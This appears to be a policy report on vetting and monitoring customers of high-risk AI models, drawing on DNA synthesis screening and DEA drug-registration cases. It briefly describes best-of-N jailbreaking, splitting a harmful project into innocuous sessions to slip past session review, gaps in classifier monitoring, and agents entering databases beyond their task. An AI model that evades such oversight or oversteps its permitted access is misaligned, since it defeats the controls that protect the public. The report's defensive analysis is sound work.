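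Applicants usually offer a work email address, a staff web page or a company registration to show that an organisation backs them. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested a fictitious laboratory that used a real Belgian biotech company's name and its web address with a different ending. Eight of ten AI screening set-ups found accurate information about the real company and cleared the fake one. An attacker could also buy an existing company to get around an age requirement, such as the one-year minimum that Larkfield had to meet. Even a genuine affiliation does not show that anyone in charge at the organisation knows about the project.

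Evidence of purpose includes a project description, earlier publications, grants and biosafety approvals. DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that customers often describe their purpose only as "research purposes". Longer answers can be hard to judge too. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders involving several organisms and came away with "new appreciation" for the people who do this work. Since a language model can now write a convincing proposal in minutes, reviewers should give more weight to papers, grants and permits that existed before the application, although these show only what the applicant has done so far.

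An applicant's ability to keep others out matters because one approval may cover a whole team. The DNA trade has a similar problem with benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, US guidance from 2023 called on manufacturers to sell machines capable of making dangerous sequences only to legitimate customers, and to track the machines' use afterwards. An applicant for AI access can name its users, describe how they log in and explain how it removes access for people who leave, but these assurances are weak evidence because anyone can copy another company's security policy. An AI developer can test part of the claim itself, for example by refusing any login without a security key, but it can't stop an authorised employee from passing an answer to someone else.

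A developer should set a minimum for each claim instead of combining the claims into one score. Otherwise a famous university's reputation could make up for an unexplained project.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, has published a detailed proposal for matching checks to risk. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, deal with specialised tools, such as models that design proteins, and not with general chatbots. They sort these tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm, and give an example of each:

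- Level 1, very low: a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules.
- Level 2, low: a general model trained on protein or genome sequences from many kinds of organism, whose results nobody has confirmed in a laboratory.
- Level 3, medium: a model that redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity.
- Level 4, high: a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do.

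The checks also depend on how people get the tool. Someone who downloads a complete model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. A developer that hosts the model on its own computers can watch for unusual requests and refuse them. Hosted access at any given level therefore needs only the checks required for a download at the level below.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
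|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer checks that an email address or phone number works and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. An institutional email address is the usual evidence, but membership of a scientific group or a reasonable explanation may also be enough.

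Users who must have a reason for access go through a stronger identity check, such as a video call or government identification. The developer also looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, they should have completed it. For a specific project, the developer examines the plans along with grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight. It may also contact someone else at the institution who knows about the work.

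Even at level 4, this framework would require less of people using a hosted tool than OpenAI requires of applicants for GPT-Rosalind, who must all describe their research. Looser rules for hosted tools make sense only if someone monitors how people use the tools, and Carter and Butchello say that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

The framework is based on expert opinion. Carter and Butchello interviewed six developers and funders about existing access schemes, then 15 other people, and held an online workshop in September 2025. They call their list of checks guidance rather than a prescription, and expect it to change. They did not test whether developers who follow it would approve fewer dangerous users.

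### How DNA companies check customers

Many of the framework's checks come from companies that make DNA to order. These companies screen their customers, and they also screen orders for "sequences of concern", which could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* sets out the usual steps.

Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders part of a dangerous virus's gene from a DNA synthesis company. The company verified the laboratory's identity and basic legitimacy when the laboratory opened its account. Now it checks the shipping and payment details, and its software flags the sequence. An employee looks up the scientist's publications, asks what the DNA is for and may ask the laboratory's biosafety officer to approve the order in writing. Carter and Butchello note that their own checks for level 4 are less extensive, partly because an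 AI tool supplies no physical material.

Rules for these checks have converged. Carter and colleagues compared four sets from 2024: a US government framework, British guidance, an industry protocol and an international standard. All four call for identity checks on every customer, and for evidence that the customer and the intended use are legitimate when someone orders a sequence of concern. They differ on what counts as proof. For example, only the British guidance and the industry protocol explicitly mention government identification for risky orders.

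The Trump administration rescinded the US framework in May 2025, and its replacement arrived only on November 5, 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays a report in *Science* that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. They don't cover other buyers, a gap that NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close.

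Screening was patchy before the new policy. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. A roadmap from IFP, a US think tank, reports that its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions.

### What tests of these checks show

In the best-known test, from 2024, Edison, Toner and Esvelt found that 36 of 38 companies would supply DNA from which a skilled person could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's consortium called the study misleading, because the companies knew that the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If the consortium is right, the result is weak evidence of how an unknown impostor would have fared, but it does suggest that a respected affiliation can make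 a company much more likely to fill an order.

Acelas and colleagues measured the customer check more directly. They built 41 profiles from the records of real researchers and paired each with an invented order. Two human experts and five AI models checked each customer's affiliation, type of institution, email domain and presence on sanctions lists, and searched for relevant earlier work. On the first four checks, the best AI set-up was right 90.2% of the time and the humans 89.0%. The AI check cost $1.18 per customer, including a person's review of its report, compared with $14.04 for a fully manual check. The researchers had to leave out several models, including GPT-5, because they often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

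With 90% accuracy per judgement and four judgements per customer, about a third of customers would have at least one error if the errors fell at random. The profiles were also easier to screen than real ones, because everyone in the main test had a public record and nobody was trying to deceive the screeners.

A better test would be to send companies a mixture of honest and dishonest customers without warning the staff who check them. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a US research consortium's plans for a similar test, using customers with different attributes. AI developers could test their own programs this way to measure error rates, which RAND had to assume for airports.

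### The cost of refusing honest people

If a program wrongly refuses a researcher, they may lose months of work or a whole project. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) includes this kind of loss, counting legitimate research that screening would delay, alter, prevent or drive out of the EU. It still estimates that compulsory screening would bring average net benefits of €4.6 billion a year, though that figure depends heavily on assumptions about rare disasters. A small group of people can also suffer large losses even when the total is favourable.

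The usual criteria favour some applicants over others. DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, even at well-established universities. Publication records favour senior scientists over students and technicians, and web searches favour old companies over new ones that don't publicise their work. Acelas and colleagues warn that reliance on public records could particularly affect researchers in low- and middle-income countries.

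Developers can reduce this bias by accepting other evidence. IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that publishes forms for DNA companies, at first wanted a biosafety sign-off from every established institution. It then learned that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, and it now recommends that these laboratories, and unfamiliar institutions, show at least two signs of legitimacy, such as legal registration, biosafety training or official certification. But attackers can then pick whichever two are easiest to fake. A developer could limit this risk by requiring at least one sign from a source the applicant doesn't control.

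Human review also helps, because a person can recognise a good reason for using a personal email address. But it is slow and expensive, reviewers may treat similar cases differently, and a persuasive liar may do better with a person than with a checklist.

A sponsor can vouch for an applicant who has no institution. Since 2010, US guidance has let DNA companies vet unaffiliated customers through references. But an attacker can impersonate or recruit a referee, and busy scientists sometimes vouch for people they barely know. Reviewers should find the referee's contact details themselves, and a referee who vouches carelessly should lose the right to vouch for others.

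Clear rules would help outsiders most, since they have no colleagues who have been through the process. Carter and Butchello want transparent criteria for this reason. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want enough uncertainty that an attacker can't tell which DNA companies might let an order through. A developer can partly meet both aims by publishing what evidence it accepts but not how it tests that evidence for fraud.

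### Who should do the checking

AI developers know what their models can do, and they will see how each customer uses them. But they also earn money from the customers they approve, and each developer has to repeat work that others have already done.

The applicant's institution knows the person and the project, so a university's biosafety officer is far more likely than a software company to notice that a proposed experiment makes no sense. However, universities want their scientists to get access, and at a nine-person firm the applicant may supervise whoever signs the form. Biosafety officers also have limited time, and Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biosecurity researcher who co-wrote the 2024 test, expects the new US DNA policy to give them a lot of extra work, according to 王.

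Commercial identity services already verify people for banks and could do the same for AI developers at little cost, but they can't judge a virology project. A specialised certifier could, but it would have a reason to approve applicants if they paid its fees.

Governments have criminal and intelligence records that companies can't see. But interviewees told Carter and Butchello that foreign users might find it hard to take part in a platform run by the US government. One added that some scientists might withhold their identities for fear of funding cuts or intimidation. The DEA's quick approvals of doctors also show that government vetting isn't always thorough.

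It makes the most sense to divide the work. An identity service can check the passport, the institution can confirm the project and its supervision, and the developer can decide what access to give. The government may be most useful in setting standards and testing the organizations that do the checks. The new DNA policy comes close to this, since officials approve suppliers and the suppliers check customers. It also shows the main risk, which is underfunding. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, will get enough money to do the work.

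### One approval for several developers

AI developers could spare their customers repeat applications by recognising each other's approvals, as some customs agencies do. Carter and colleagues describe similar proposals for a pre-approval that any DNA supplier could accept. The effect on security depends on how developers share the approval.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each check stops 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses 10% of honest applicants. Suppose also that everyone applies to all three developers and that the developers' errors are independent.

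| Arrangement | Attacker gets into at least one | Attacker gets into all three | Honest applicant gets into none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer checks separately | 27% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One shared check decides for all three | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Approval by any one counts with all three | 27% | 27% | 0.1% |

If the three models are close substitutes, an attacker needs only one of them, so a single shared check protects the public best. But one mistake in that check shuts an honest applicant out of all three. If developers instead accept each other's approvals, honest applicants are less likely to be shut out, but attackers can look for the most careless developer. In practice these differences would be smaller, because a fake company that fools one reviewer will probably fool the next. Developers that pooled their budgets could also afford a better check than any of them could alone.

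A shared check needs an appeals process. In 2010 the US government declined to recommend one for refused DNA orders, arguing that companies already reserved the right to turn down orders for many reasons. That argument is much weaker when one refusal shuts an applicant out of every provider that uses the check.

A mistaken approval is hard to withdraw everywhere at once. In 2010, the US government rejected a list of customers approved to buy DNA, because companies would have had to share their customer lists and the approved list would have needed constant updating. Online certificates that expire after a few months would make updating easier, but someone would still have to record which developers had accepted each one.

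Developers can limit the damage from a mistaken approval by sharing the results of individual checks instead of a full approval. A certificate could state which of the four claims someone has checked, how and when. One developer could then accept another's passport check but do its own review of the project, so a mistake about the project wouldn't spread.

### An application without an institution

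Grace Nabirye, a hypothetical applicant, is a virologist in Kampala whose university contract has ended. She has genetic sequences of bird flu from local poultry markets and wants an AI model to help her spot mutations that might let the virus infect mammals. The results could give early warning of an outbreak, but they could also be misused.

An applicant without an organisation can't apply for GPT-Rosalind. Under the NTI framework, though, she could probably use even a hosted level 4 tool if she proved her identity, belonged to a relevant scientific group and had published in the field. She would struggle to qualify for a download, which requires proof of a specific project, such as a grant or institutional oversight.

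Suppose a developer agrees to consider her. She proves her identity by showing her passport on a video call. In place of an employer, she names her former head of department and a vet at the government laboratory that collected the samples. The reviewer finds both through official websites and phones them. They can confirm her past work and the origin of the samples, but neither can supervise her or take away her login.

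Her plan fits her four published papers on bird flu. It involves only interpreting existing sequences, not designing new ones, so the developer can write that limit into her approval. She works alone on one laptop and logs in with a security key. Working alone removes the risk of a colleague borrowing the account, but it also means no colleague would notice a thief using it.

The developer could reasonably approve her for six months, with one login to a hosted model and help only with interpreting sequences from her samples. To get this far by lying, she would have needed a false passport, a false publication record and two accomplices at official phone numbers. If she is who she says she is but means harm, she will pass every check, and only the limits on her access will reduce what she can do.

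A three-hour review at the $54 an hour that Acelas and colleagues assume would cost $162, more than eleven times the cost of their ordinary manual check. Few developers will spend that on a customer who may never pay them much. A program that wants applicants like Nabirye will probably need a separate budget for them, much as OpenAI already pays for access for the biodefence developers it sponsors.

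## How could use be audited after approval?

After approving a customer, a developer can audit the customer's control over its accounts, its pattern of use, and the content of its sessions. Checking controls and patterns takes little work and reveals few secrets, but only the content shows what the model helped someone do. Customers with sensitive work often don't want the developer to read that content. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some customers store it themselves and investigate any alerts. This protects secrets, but it can leave the evidence of misuse in the hands of the customer suspected of it.

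### Controls, patterns and content

| What the auditor examines | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls: who has an account, how they log in, how the customer removes leavers | Account lists, login records and security settings | The developer |
| | Staff lists, background checks and records of company devices | The customer |
| Pattern of use | Times and volumes of requests, models used, results from automated filters | Mostly the developer |
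| Content | Prompts, answers and the steps a model took | The developer, the customer or nobody, depending on the contract |

Software can check some controls continuously. A workspace in Anthropic's developer console, for example, stays inactive until its login settings meet the security program's requirements. But Anthropic relies on the customer's word for background checks.

Other checks need records from both the customer and Anthropic. Suppose a tester leaves Larkfield, the invented security firm, on March 31, and Anthropic's records show a login under that tester's name on April 9. Neither company could spot the problem from its own records alone. If Anthropic asked customers each quarter for a list of people who had left, it could find such logins without reading any prompts.

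An auditor can use patterns in account activity to decide where to look. If someone logs in to an account from a new country, a thief may have the password, or a tester may be travelling. The auditor would have to ask the customer or read the sessions to find out which.

### "Know Your Scientist"

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a system for biology tools that draws on all three kinds of evidence. They note that software can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. It can compare the design with known pathogens, but a new threat may not resemble any of them. They therefore want the companies and laboratories that host these tools to pay more attention to who uses them.

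The approach comes from banks' efforts to stop money laundering. A bank usually can't tell from a single transfer whether the money is criminal, so it verifies customers' identities, refuses customers on sanctions lists, and then watches for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer. Banks need both identity checks and monitoring because an identity check can't detect misuse that begins later, and monitoring can't show who is responsible if the bank doesn't know its customers.

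The proposal has three layers:

1. **Institutional responsibility.** Researchers apply through their university or employer, which confirms who they are and vouches for the project. The host decides which institutions to trust. Someone without an institution needs one as a sponsor, and any misuse counts against the sponsor.
2. **Output screening.** Software compares the sequences that the tool produces with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If it flags a sequence resembling a flu virus, a reviewer would let a flu-vaccine researcher continue but would question someone who had said they were studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.
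3. **Monitoring over time.** The host looks for repeated flags, unexpected access and work that departs from the stated purpose. Once enough of these signals build up, a person reviews the case and decides what to do.

The division of labour makes sense because only the host can see how the researcher uses the tool, but the host knows far less about the researcher than the institution does.

Feldman and colleagues did not build a prototype of their design, test it or estimate how many attackers it would catch. They say the thresholds for flagging will need "empirical tuning", and they let each host decide on review times, appeals and the criteria for trusting an institution.

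The comparison with banking supports only part of their case. They point out that payment systems still work at global scale despite identity checks and monitoring. This suggests that honest users can live with both, but it doesn't show how much money laundering the banks catch. Unusual behaviour may also be a weaker warning sign in research than in banking, because a scientist who gets a surprising result has good reason to start asking about something else.

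Making institutions responsible could also discourage them from reporting their own staff, because under the proposal an institution that repeatedly vouches for problematic users can lose access for everyone there. To counter this, a host would have to be more lenient with institutions that promptly report a problem than with those that hide one.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a careful insider could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice, and that their system can't cover tools people run on their own computers. The second gap is large. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards, and another study in which 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source. Developers can't audit how people use the copies they download because they never receive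 logs from them.

### How many sessions does someone have to read?

Suppose that members of a verified tier hold 10,000 sessions in a month, that 10 of those sessions involve misuse, and that staff have time to read 300. If staff choose sessions at random, they have about a 26% chance of finding at least one case of misuse, because the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − 300/10,000)^10, or 74%. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 2,600 sessions. At fifteen minutes each, that is 650 hours, or about a month's work for four people.

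A classifier, software that sorts sessions by how suspicious they look, can make this far more efficient. If it flags 500 sessions that include 8 of the 10, staff who read 300 of the flagged sessions have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 8, and will find about five on average.

But if the classifier misses all ten, staff who read only flagged sessions will find none of them, even if they read all 500. To them, a month of undetected misuse will look the same as a month without any. They could guard against this by spending some of their time on unflagged sessions.

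| How staff use their 300 reviews | Chance of finding misuse if the classifier flags 8 of the 10 | Chance if it flags none |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 26% | 26% |
| All on flagged sessions | More than 99% | 0% |
| 200 on flagged sessions, 100 on unflagged ones | 98% | 10% |

The mixed plan gives up very little when the classifier works. When the classifier fails, staff have only a 10% chance of finding the misuse in one month, but about a 72% chance of finding some of it within a year if it continues at the same rate. The developer can also learn from each case what its classifier is missing.

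These figures assume that reviewers recognise misuse when they read it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of finding a bad session in 300 random reviews falls from 26% to 14%. The chance could be lower still if an attacker splits a harmful project into ordinary questions, because each session may look harmless on its own.

To catch that attacker, a reviewer has to read many of the same customer's sessions together. But if 200 customers have 50 sessions each, reviewing 300 sessions covers only six customers in full. If one customer is responsible for all the misuse, six customers chosen at random have a 3% chance of including that one. Developers should let software compare sessions across all customers and save full readings for customers whose patterns look suspicious.

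Finding a suspicious session achieves little unless someone follows it up, which CTPAT's staff rarely did after incidents involving members.

### When customers want their sessions kept secret

Many organisations have asked for zero data retention, which means the AI developer doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request. They want to protect confidential information, such as a drug company's unpublished compounds or a security team's list of unfixed flaws.

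In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for sessions with its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff could not read the stored sessions by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

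Many companies still found the rule hard to accept, especially in regulated industries where only certain people may see legal papers or drug-safety reports. In September Anthropic announced an alternative for eligible customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule stayed in place for other subscribers to these models. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. For them, Anthropic temporarily gave up the monitoring across sessions that it had called necessary in June.

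#### Logs that the customer holds

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a company store its sessions in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software looks across recent sessions for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and sends any alerts to the company, whose own staff investigate. The system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations.

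OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's storage rule. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide, explains how it works. When a classifier flags a session or OpenAI's sampling policy selects one, the system writes an encrypted copy to the customer's storage, where it stays for 30 days. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert and can act on it. The customer can share the content to appeal.

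These systems suit a large bank worried about stolen logins or a rogue employee, because its security team has good reason to investigate. At Larkfield, a firm of nine people, the alert may go to the person who caused it or to a friend, which makes the systems much less suitable. A front company set up to obtain access would ignore the alerts.

An alert that omits the flagged content is also less informative in a verified tier than elsewhere. A warning of "offensive cyber activity" would be alarming at an insurance company, but Larkfield's approved work would trigger it every day.

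Verified customers can still get zero-retention terms. Anthropic lets organisations exempt from its storage rule use its security program with zero retention for internal work, but it requires storage for the customer-facing products it approves. OpenAI tells customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention to check that Private Safety Processing is set up, so it can at least look for patterns across their sessions.

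#### Review on demand

A developer could leave sessions unread until it has a reason to ask for them. OpenAI requires organisations applying to its security program to be willing to answer further questions after they get access. Under its data policy, OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer to investigate or prevent severe risks, and then store and read the sessions that its classifiers flag.

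Such requests give the customer time to prepare. OpenAI promises written notice before it withdraws zero retention, so a customer who was misusing the model would know to stop. Storing data from then on won't recover earlier sessions, and any copies the customer holds may expire after 30 days. A customer's refusal to cooperate is some evidence of misuse, but an honest firm may also refuse because its own clients forbid disclosure.

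#### Outside auditors

An independent auditor could read the customer's sessions under a confidentiality agreement and tell the developer only whether the customer kept to its approved use. This protects the customer's secrets better than giving the developer access, and the auditor is less likely to share the customer's interest in finding no violations.

An auditor qualified to judge virus research is expensive, and one whom the customer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic already accepts a form of outside audit when in-house testing teams apply. They can document their security program with, among other things, a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Such a report can show that the company promptly revokes departing employees' access, but it wouldn't normally examine what people asked an AI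 model.

#### Automated summaries

Software can also summarize the sessions for reviewers. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* describes how Anthropic combines summaries of many interactions to detect large-scale harms, such as influence operations, that no single conversation would reveal. Summaries help with secrecy and also with volume, since a person can read a page about a customer's month much faster than the sessions themselves.

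A reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell what it omitted. "Helped optimise a protein's binding" could describe work on a medicine or on a virus, and the difference may lie in one line of a prompt. A dishonest user could also write prompts to mislead the summarising software. A summary detailed enough to settle these doubts may reveal the secret the customer wanted to protect.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. That may be fine for large companies that can do the investigating themselves. For a verified tier, a developer could combine the methods by letting the customer hold the logs if it agrees before approval to keep them for a year and, after a severe alert, to open them to an auditor the developer chooses. A customer too small or too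 new to earn that trust would have to let the developer store its sessions.

### Shared accounts and software agents

An auditor also has to know who was using the account. If three of Larkfield's testers share a login, their combined activity may look like one person working 20 hours a day, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them sent a particular request. A stolen login causes the same problem because the thief's requests are logged alongside the owner's.

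Individual accounts with physical security keys prevent most of this. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) requires such keys for individual members from September. Software can't tap a physical key, so a company's programs often identify themselves with a stored password called an API key, which anyone can copy. Anthropic requires customers in its two upper security tiers to turn off API keys. It recommends a method in which the customer's own systems confirm each program's identity instead.

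Auditing is also difficult when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps without supervision. The log may correctly show who started the agent even though that person never asked for what it did. Anthropic designed its new monitoring partly for such cases, including agents that exploit a flaw to get into a database nobody told them to enter.

Auditing an agent requires a record of what it did as well as what people typed. The instruction may be a single line, such as "test the client's network", after which the agent works for ten hours. The auditor needs to know who started the agent, what it had permission to do, which tools it used, which systems it contacted and whether it started other agents. Pogorelec describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. An auditor who read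 only one session would have seen only part of the attack.

Some of this checking can happen before the agent acts. OpenAI encourages its security customers to use an automatic reviewer that examines actions requiring extra permissions and can block destructive ones. The reviewer is optional and can make mistakes.

A simpler check would have Larkfield register, before each job, the network addresses it is allowed to test. Software could then compare them with every address the agent contacts and alert both Larkfield and the developer to any mismatch. Nobody would have to read the session or judge the tester's intentions. However, the check works only if the agent's traffic passes through a system that records it, which Larkfield would have to set up.

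### When to review a customer again

Routine audits check whether a customer is following the terms of its approval, but some changes raise doubts about whether the developer should continue that approval.

A new use is one reason to review a customer's access again. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email to a customer, limits access to the uses the customer described in its application. A firm approved to analyse malware should have to apply again if it starts writing exploits, and so should a laboratory that moves from plant viruses to human ones. Some firms won't notice that they have gone beyond their approved uses, so the developer should also compare recent activity with the original application.

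Someone the developer never vetted could take over a verified AI account by buying the company that holds it, just as a buyer could take over a pharmacy's DEA registration. Anthropic already collects company registration numbers, so it could use software to monitor official company registers for new directors or owners. Registers can be slow or incomplete, so customers should also have to report a sale before it happens.

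A wrongful approval can do more harm when the model is more capable. OpenAI already requires a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's tiers cover its Mythos models from version 5.1 onwards, so a member presumably receives each new version without another review. Reviewing every customer at every release would be impractical when new models arrive every few weeks. A developer could instead require a new review when its own risk rating goes up. OpenAI's rating for cyber capability, for example, rose from "High" for GPT-5.6 Sol in August to "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra by that model's launch.

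Approvals should also expire, because developers will miss some of these changes. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) notes that banks traditionally built a customer's profile when the account opened and often left the risk rating unchanged unless someone updated it by hand, so they could miss a change in the customer's behaviour. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's security program page gives an expiry date for approvals. For offensive security work, a yearly review of changes in the customer's staff, ownership and projects would be reasonable. A renewal form that software approves automatically, as with most of DEA's renewals for doctors, would add little.

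The developer must also decide which rules apply at renewal. After its own error disrupted some members' access in 2026, OpenAI asked them to verify again under its current requirements and warned that they might not regain access. Using current rules is sensible because the old ones may be too loose for today's models, but a researcher could lose access halfway through a project without having done anything wrong. Unless it has a specific concern, a developer should give notice of new requirements and leave existing access in place while it reviews the renewal.

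## When should access be suspended or revoked?

When an audit or an alert reveals a problem, the developer has to decide whether to withdraw access before or after hearing from the customer. Withdrawing access first makes sense only if serious harm could happen while the two are talking. US drug law makes the same distinction, and DEA had trouble with both approaches in its case against the wholesaler Morris & Dickson. It dropped an emergency suspension after sixteen days, then took five years to decide on revocation.

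### Four grounds for withdrawing access

Suspected misuse is the hardest reason to act on because the developer has only part of the evidence. The customer may have the rest, such as a hospital's permission for a test. Waiting is dangerous if the suspicion is right, but acting immediately punishes Larkfield for approved work if it is wrong.

Software can usually check whether a member still meets a standing condition. Individual members of OpenAI's security program lose their approval if they turn off the required account protection or no longer have a qualifying hardware key. They keep their ordinary account and chats. To return, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. The new identity check is sensible because a thief may have changed the settings, but it is harder to see why someone who merely replaced a lost key should risk a refusal.

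False statements in an application matter because the developer relied on them when it approved the customer. OpenAI's terms for organisations that join the security program class both false information and a failure to report changes as material breaches of contract. A firm that forgot to update its address would therefore be in breach along with one that invented a client, though only the invented client gives the developer a reason for distrust. A fairer test is whether the developer would have approved the customer if it had known the truth.

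The last ground for revoking access is a change of policy, where the customer has done nothing wrong. The Korean chip plants that lost validated end-user status in 2025 had four months to adjust. Anthropic's customers had no warning on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which customers were US nationals.

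Within days of the ban, security experts were urging the government to lift it, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026). One of them, Alex Stamos, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found only risks that other public models also pose, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

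A developer can't warn customers about changes that it isn't warned about itself. But it can promise notice of its own policy changes, and it can make sure that losing access because of such changes doesn't count against a customer's record.

| Ground | First response | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected misuse | Narrow access at once, and suspend it if serious harm could come before a review ends | An explanation that fits the evidence |
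| Failed standing condition | A warning with a deadline, or an immediate pause if the account is open to thieves | Automatic once the customer has fixed the problem |
| False statement | A request for an explanation, then revocation if the truth would have changed the decision | A new application after a waiting period |
| Change of policy | Notice, with access continuing until a set date | An application under the new rules, with no mark against the customer |

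### DEA's two routes

The slower of DEA's two routes begins with an order to show cause, which requires a registrant to explain why it should keep its registration. U.S. Code's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration* (2021) lists five grounds for revoking a registration: a materially false application, a drug-related felony conviction, the loss of a state licence, exclusion from certain federal health programs, and conduct that makes the registration "inconsistent with the public interest".

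The order must set out DEA's reasons and cite the laws that the registrant allegedly broke. The registrant gets at least 30 days before it has to appear, and DEA must consider any plan the registrant submits to correct the problem. If the case goes ahead, an administrative law judge at the agency hears both sides and recommends a decision to DEA's Administrator. The registrant can keep trading in the meantime unless DEA has also suspended it.

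The faster route is an immediate suspension order, which takes effect before any hearing. DEA can issue one only if there is "imminent danger to the public health or safety". The law defines this as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that, without the suspension, someone will die, suffer serious injury or abuse a controlled drug. The threat must also come from the registrant's failure to meet its obligations. Proof of past violations is therefore not enough. Foley's *Pharmacies*, a law firm's note, says DEA has historically had difficulty showing imminent danger. The suspension lasts until the case is over, including any court review, unless DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it.

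### The Morris & Dickson case

Morris & Dickson, a family company in Louisiana, was the fourth-largest drug wholesaler in the United States. DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023) reports that in 2017 investigators looking into pharmacies with high opioid sales found that the company supplied some of them. DEA alleged that between January 2014 and April 2018 the company shipped about 7,000 unusually large orders of oxycodone and almost 5,000 of hydrocodone. In that time it sent DEA three suspicious-order reports.

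The company bought outside reports on its customers and kept shipping even though the reports repeatedly pointed to warning signs. In one note, an employee complained of a pharmacy's "Too much cash, too much growth" and planned to warn the pharmacy. When the company cleared a doubtful order, it kept no formal record of why.

On May 2, 2018, DEA suspended the company's two registrations and started proceedings to revoke them. Six days later a federal judge temporarily restored the registrations, ruling that the suspension itself had created an imminent danger to public health and that the company had a good chance of proving DEA had acted arbitrarily (Associated Press, 2018). The company's president had testified that it would go out of business within days. He also argued that most large orders turn out to be clerical errors, and that his specialised customers could not be compared with nearby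 chain stores.

DEA withdrew the suspension on May 18 without explaining why in its court filing. The company had told the court that DEA's methods were shaky, according to Law360's *Morris & Dickson Co L L C v. Sessions et al* (2018), and it was right on one point, the cut-off for unusually large orders. DEA calculated the cut-off by adding three times the spread of the middle half of orders to the median. It should have added that amount to the 75th percentile. Suppose a quarter of orders are below 400 pills, half are below 500 and three-quarters are below 700. The middle half then spans 300 pills, so the cut-off should be 700 + 900 = 1,600. DEA's method gives 500 + 900 = 1,400, which flags too many orders.

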